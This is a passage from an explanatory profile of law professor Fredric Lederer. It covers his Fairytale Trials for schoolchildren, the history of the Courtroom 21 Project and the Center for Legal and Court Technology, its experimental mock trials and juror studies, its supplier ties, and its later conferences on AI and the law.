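Some of Lederer's teaching was for people outside law school. He co-edited *Aspects of American Law* (1988), curriculum materials for high schools and colleges, and *Concepts of American Law* (1991), for middle schools. He was editor-in-chief of *Basic Virginia Law for Non-Lawyers*, first published in 1993. His center also credits him with two educational television series about law but doesn't give their titles or dates.

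His best-known work of this kind is the Fairytale Trials, in which law students play characters from children's stories and schoolchildren serve as the jury. The Center for Legal and Court Technology's *Fairytale Trials* describes the program as his concept. William & Mary's *Fifth grade jurors reach verdict at Cinderella trial* reports that he had been staging such trials for about 25 years by November 2011, when fifth graders from three elementary schools heard a libel case against Cinderella. Her stepmother claimed that Cinderella had made up stories for a memoir to get on television. Most jurors believed Cinderella, perhaps because Gretel testified that the stepmother was the witch who had tried to eat her and Hansel.

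Lederer usually plays the judge. In 2013 he presided over a Goldilocks trial for kindergartners and first graders, according to WYDaily's *Fairy Tale Trial Teaches Law to Elementary Students* (2013). In 2016 he presided over *Kingdom v. Pigge*, in which a pig was accused of luring a wolf down his chimney into a pot of boiling water. The defense lawyer said the pig was defending his home, but the water contained carrots and celery, and the prosecution had a Facebook post of the pig eating a "Wolf Wrap Supreme". By a show of hands, the children convicted him of attempted murder.

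In William & Mary's *Jack Pigge convicted in law school's fairy-tale trial*, Lederer said the aim of the trials was to give people a basic understanding of the legal system by starting young and making it fun. Educators in Texas and parts of the Midwest have adapted the trial scripts. Nobody seems to have measured what the children learn, but Robb Ponton, a teacher at the Cinderella trial, said his students had already drafted their own fairy tale trials.

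## How did Courtroom 21 become the Center for Legal and Court Technology, and what does Lederer do there now?

Courtroom 21 began when a maker of court-reporting equipment offered to fit out a single courtroom. It grew into a center that runs experimental trials, advises courts and, since 2017, studies the legal problems that artificial intelligence may cause. It took the name Center for Legal and Court Technology in 2005 or 2006. Lederer has directed it from the start and was still its director in November 2026.

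### An offer from Stenograph

Stenograph Corporation makes equipment for court reporters, who take down what people say in court. The company offered the equipment for a "Computer-Integrated Courtroom" to the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit in Williamsburg that serves the US state courts. The NCSC had no courtroom, so it asked Lederer, whose law school was next door. He agreed to host the project in the school's McGlothlin Courtroom.

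Stenograph supplied two systems. One put a transcript on screen as people spoke. The other recorded the courtroom with several cameras, showed their views in one frame, and could connect to a defendant elsewhere for an arraignment, the hearing where the defendant enters a plea. Martin Gruen, then president of Sight and Sound Solutions, installed the equipment.

The Center for Legal & Court Technology's *History of The McGlothlin Courtroom* dates the start of this work to 1992, but Lederer told William & Mary Law School in about 2010 that Stenograph came in 1993. Both could be right if the offer came in one year and much of the work followed in the next. The Courtroom 21 Project opened on September 13, 1993, as a joint project of the law school and the NCSC.

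The two accounts also differ on who deserves the most credit. The law school's dean called Lederer the "driving force" behind the courtroom, while the center's history uses that phrase for David Buswell, a Stenograph representative who took up the idea of turning the room into an international model.

The project had no budget, and the work soon outgrew its volunteers. The National Court Reporters Foundation paid for the first staff member, a court reporter named April Artegian, who became administrator and managed the court record. Richard Herrmann, a Delaware litigator who had lectured on law firm technology since 1983, was the first individual donor. He paid for the first full-time administrator, Carol Ely, and the first student fellowships. Gruen gave equipment, money and many unpaid hours. Other companies provided most of the hardware. James McMillan of the NCSC said in Washington Technology's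 *Campus Courtroom Showcases Legal Technologies* that they had given or lent $1 million worth by about 1996.

### What people could do in the courtroom

Newcombe, a journalist who described the room for *Government Technology* in about 1995, found most of the equipment unobtrusive. A judge could read testimony on a monitor within seconds of hearing it, or confer with lawyers by video from chambers. A lawyer at the podium could put a document under a camera, or call up a stored image by scanning a bar code with a pen. Each juror had a monitor for exhibits, animations and live video. Witnesses could testify from elsewhere, and students could use a mock jail to practice arraignments in which the defendant never came to court. Five ceiling cameras followed the proceedings, and the speaker automatically took up the largest part of the screen.

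The equipment was commercially available and reasonably priced, so that state courts could adopt what they needed. Lederer told Newcombe that the room was a place for experiments and not a model, and that other courts could learn from its mistakes. For instance, hard walls caused trouble for the voice-activated cameras, and a concrete floor made wiring difficult.

He was already cautious about video in criminal cases because of the defendant's right to confront witnesses. Even a video arraignment raised a problem, because a defense lawyer who stays with the client leaves the prosecutor alone with the judge, while one who goes to court leaves the client alone.

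William & Mary has long called the McGlothlin Courtroom the most technologically advanced trial and appellate courtroom in the world. No independent body seems to have ranked courtrooms this way. Lederer defended the description in William & Mary's *McGlothlin Courtroom renovation completed*, saying that other courtrooms could do some of the same things but none could do all of them as quickly and thoroughly.

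Laurence West-Knights, an English barrister, attended a conference on Courtroom 21 in 1998. He described the courtroom in *The Courtroom of the Present* (1998), published by SCL, a British society for technology law of which he was vice-chairman. He wrote that the room contained practically every known technological aid to litigation but had hosted only one real case, an appeal before five judges, two of whom appeared remotely. The court was probably the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which has five judges.

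West-Knights liked much of what he saw but wasn't sure that courts needed all of it. Real-time transcription takes one or two highly trained people working constantly, and he thought it would save no court time unless judges learned to use it. Donald Walter, a federal judge from Louisiana, had banned paper from his courtroom and believed that this often cut trial time by 30 to 50 percent. West-Knights wrote that this saved the parties time but didn't necessarily save the court money.

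Other courts copied Courtroom 21. New York opened Courtroom 2000 in Manhattan in December 1997 and, according to DiGiovanna, modeled it on the one in Williamsburg. West-Knights heard that few lawyers were using the equipment in New York City's only pilot project, which must have been the same courtroom. In Florida, the Ninth Judicial Circuit built a replica called Courtroom 23. "They alpha test it and we beta test in a live courtroom," its court administrator, Matt Benefiel, said in Government Technology's *Technology on Trial*.

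Courtroom 23 was a founding member of the project's network of affiliated courts, which had about 25 members in 2002. Membership cost $5,000 and included access to the project's research and discounts of up to 20 percent on technology. A court now pays $200 a year.

### Trials as experiments

The project runs mock trials, called Lab Trials, as experiments. Law students act as the lawyers, a real judge presides, and the organizers build the case around a technology or legal problem they want to test.

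*United States v. NewLife MedTech* was a manslaughter prosecution in April 2002. The company had redesigned its stent, a device for opening clogged arteries, to cut costs without asking regulators to approve the change, and the first patient to receive the new version died. The jurors saw a hologram of the circulatory system. The defense blamed the surgeon and relied on a nurse whose credibility depended on whether she could have seen his wrists during the operation.

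Lederer (2005), in *Courtroom Technology*, described what happened next. Scientists from Santa Barbara had rebuilt the operating room as a virtual reality scene. The nurse put on a headset and looked around from the place where she had stood, while the jury watched her view on a large screen. She couldn't see the surgeon's wrists, and her testimony collapsed. (Government Technology reported that jurors wore goggles too, and that some became dizzy.)

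The episode shows the risks of such evidence as well as its value. A small measurement error could have discredited an honest witness just as thoroughly. Lederer advised lawyers who wanted to keep such evidence out that unfair prejudice might be their best objection.

*United States v. Varic*, the trial held on October 16, 2010, tested whether someone could plant convincing evidence on another person's computer. The defendant was charged with trying to obtain a child from abroad as household help. The evidence against her was mostly emails, which she claimed a third party had fabricated to frame her. Judge Barbara Rothstein, who directed the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, presided. The Justice Department supplied the expert witnesses, and community members served as jurors. According to William & Mary's *Law School's Lab Trial to test admission of allegedly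 fabricated computer evidence*, the organizers wanted to know how well jurors could follow computer experts and where they might become confused or dismissive.

The jurors filled in questionnaires before and after the trial. Lederer said shortly afterward that they knew far more about technology than the center had expected. He was still analyzing the data, and the law school's account mentions no verdict.

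Several Lab Trials tested cross-border procedures. In 2001 a prosecutor questioned a key witness from the United Kingdom. In 2003, in a case about financing al Qaeda, a witness in Australia claimed attorney-client privilege under the laws of three countries, and three courts held a joint hearing by video. The Courtroom 21 Project's *William and Mary's Courtroom 21 to Test New Technology-Based Solution* (2005) announced that year's trial, which concerned a couple whose son was in Mexico with his mother and whose daughter was in Virginia with her father. Courts in the two countries were to hold joint hearings on custody and issue joint or parallel orders.

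Trials like these are useful for finding practical problems. In 2002, for example, a lawyer used instant messaging to object to evidence, which worked well for the judge and lawyers but mystified the jury. The trials don't reliably measure the technology's effects, because no second jury hears the same case without it.

The project also ran controlled experiments. The most important compared medical experts who testified in person with experts who testified by video, in injury cases where the defendant admitted liability and disputed only the damages. Lederer reported no statistically significant difference in the awards. He didn't say how many juries took part, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The result is also weak evidence about criminal trials, because he had not managed to run a similar experiment on them. He thought remote testimony was probably "safe" in criminal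 trials if the witness appeared life-size behind the witness stand, under oath and subject to cross-examination. But he admitted that nobody could tell whether distance made a witness more willing to lie.

Justice Antonin Scalia was much more skeptical. In 2002, when the Supreme Court declined to send Congress a rule allowing remote testimony in federal criminal trials, he wrote that "virtual confrontation might be sufficient to protect virtual constitutional rights" but doubted that it could protect real ones.

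The question soon came up in a real capital case, that of Lee Boyd Malvo, one of the two Washington snipers. His lawyers wanted witnesses from the United States, Jamaica and Antigua, and the judge suggested that many of them could testify by video. Lederer's project studied the idea, and he told the court it was feasible and might save money. The prosecution objected, and the judge refused to allow it. Lederer suspected that the lack of a Virginia statute expressly permitting video testimony influenced her. The defendant's right to confront his accusers was not the obstacle, since the defense wanted to call these witnesses.

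### What jurors made of the screens

In the late 1990s the project showed a trial with as much technology as possible to eight jurors aged 18 to 70. The researchers had expected complaints, but the jurors generally approved. They worried only that there were so many screens they didn't know where to look.

A larger study dealt with technology in the jury room. In *Empirical Research Report*, Lederer (2002) described surveys of state and federal courts and two controlled studies of jurors who used technology to review exhibits while deliberating. The project then tested its design in real cases in Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit and the federal court in Oregon, and wrote a manual for court administrators. The State Justice Institute, which funds improvements in state courts, paid for the research.

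Lederer later wrote that jurors were at ease with the equipment, and that one of them couldn't imagine deliberating without it. Their comfort doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Jurors who dislike computers might leave the exhibits to others, and easier access to electronic evidence might help the prosecution if it supplies most of that evidence.

Other experiments produced less expected results. Lawyers like to enlarge one passage of a document on screen. When the enlargement covered the rest of the page, or the page disappeared too quickly, jurors concluded that the lawyer was hiding something. Jurors also felt sorry for a lawyer whose equipment failed, but not enough to decide the case in the lawyer's favor.

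### A new name and a rebuilt courtroom

The project changed its name between March 2005, when it was still called Courtroom 21, and December 19, 2006, when the Court Technology Bulletin (2006), an NCSC publication, quoted an announcement from the "Center for Legal and Court Technology (formerly the Courtroom 21 Project)". Nobody seems to have published a reason, but the old name had probably become too narrow. The announcement was for a conference on privacy and public access to court records, which has little to do with courtroom equipment, and Lederer said in about 2010 that "courtrooms are only part of what we deal with."

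In the summer of 2009 the center stripped most of the McGlothlin Courtroom to its cinderblock walls and concrete floor and rebuilt it. Participating companies supplied almost $1.5 million in technology and millwork, according to William & Mary Law School. The university valued the replacement technology alone at about $1.8 million. The new jury box could accommodate jurors with visual or mobility impairments with almost no notice. By 2010 the center had about 20 full-time and part-time staff and about 40 law students.

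Much of the center's later work concerned remote participation in court proceedings. In a 2012 demonstration with Fairfax County, Virginia, a court reporter worked remotely. He could slow the audio when people spoke quickly and catch up when they paused, and he emailed the final transcript 30 minutes after the judge finished speaking, according to William & Mary. The center has also experimented with holograms of witnesses, according to Law360's *Va. Law School Experiments With Holographic Testimony*.

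The center had been using video for years when the COVID-19 pandemic closed courthouses, though Lederer said it had not expected to work entirely online. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, asked the center to evaluate how 12 major agencies had conducted remote hearings. In *The Center for Legal & Court Technology*, a 2021 profile, Lederer called the evaluation the center's biggest public-interest project of the year.

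### The suppliers' interest

Lederer said in 2009 that companies lend the center new products because they hope its many visitors will see them. The center reports faults to the companies and suggests improvements. The loans give it equipment it could hardly afford to buy, including competing products it can compare, but they also give it a reason to keep its suppliers happy. A company that lends a product for publicity won't welcome a finding that courts don't need it, and no manufacturer has an interest in showing that paper works just as well.

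Stenograph and the court reporters' foundation, both early sponsors, stood to gain if courts chose real-time transcription over audio recording, because transcription requires a court reporter and recording can replace one. Gruen, who installed the first equipment and became the center's deputy director, also designed court systems commercially and advised several large manufacturers.

None of this proves that a supplier influenced a result. The center published findings that must have been unwelcome to sellers of display software. The jury-room study had outside funding, and the Federal Judicial Center helped with its survey. Still, the finding on remote medical experts would be more convincing if researchers with no ties to the industry replicated it.

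### Artificial intelligence

The center turned to AI in 2017 with a grant from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The money came from Cisco, the network equipment company, according to the center's *About Us* page. Lederer later called the shift to AI probably the most important change in the center's work. With Iria Giuffrida, who became the center's deputy director, and Nicolas Vermeys of the Université de Montréal, he taught a course called "AI and More" on the legal issues that AI and related technologies were likely to raise.

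The three also wrote "A Legal Perspective on the Trials and Tribulations of AI" (2018), on how AI, internet-connected devices and smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) would affect the law. Lederer wrote "Here There Be Dragons" (2020) for judges, about how they were likely to encounter AI. His 2022 article "Problematic AI" is about when people should use it.

That article gave its name to a series of conferences. The first, on February 10, 2023, covered how predictive AI can produce wrong results and how to detect the subtle ones, according to William & Mary's *Problematic AI* (2023). The conference on February 9, 2024, covered generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. William & Mary Law School's *Center for Legal & Court Technology Hosts Conference on Problematic Generative AI* reports that participants wanted regulations to distinguish between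 uses and users, though some warned against over-regulating technology that existing laws already covered.

The third conference, on February 7, 2025, compared how governments, companies and universities approached AI governance. Attendees voted unanimously to hold another in 2026, and the organizers were scheduling it, according to William & Mary Law School's *Center for Legal & Court Technology Hosts Third Problematic AI Conference*. A fourth conference doesn't seem to have taken place under the "Problematic AI" name. The center instead scheduled a conference on AI and the courts for October 12–13, 2026, with two of the same partners, the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative and the Montreal Cyberjustice Laboratory.

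The program in the Center for Legal & Court Technology's *AI & Courts* (2026) began with what courts would like AI to do, and also asked how AI might change court practice if the law did not restrict it. The patrons included Loom Analytics, which sells software for managing evidence and whose chief executive was one of the speakers. The center's relationship with suppliers has thus continued in its work on AI.

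Two of the people who kept Courtroom 21 going in the 1990s are still involved. The Center for Legal & Court Technology lists Gruen as director of courtroom technology and Herrmann as senior legal advisor. Lederer is still the center's director and a Chancellor Professor of Law, according to the law school's listing in July 2026 and the center's in November.
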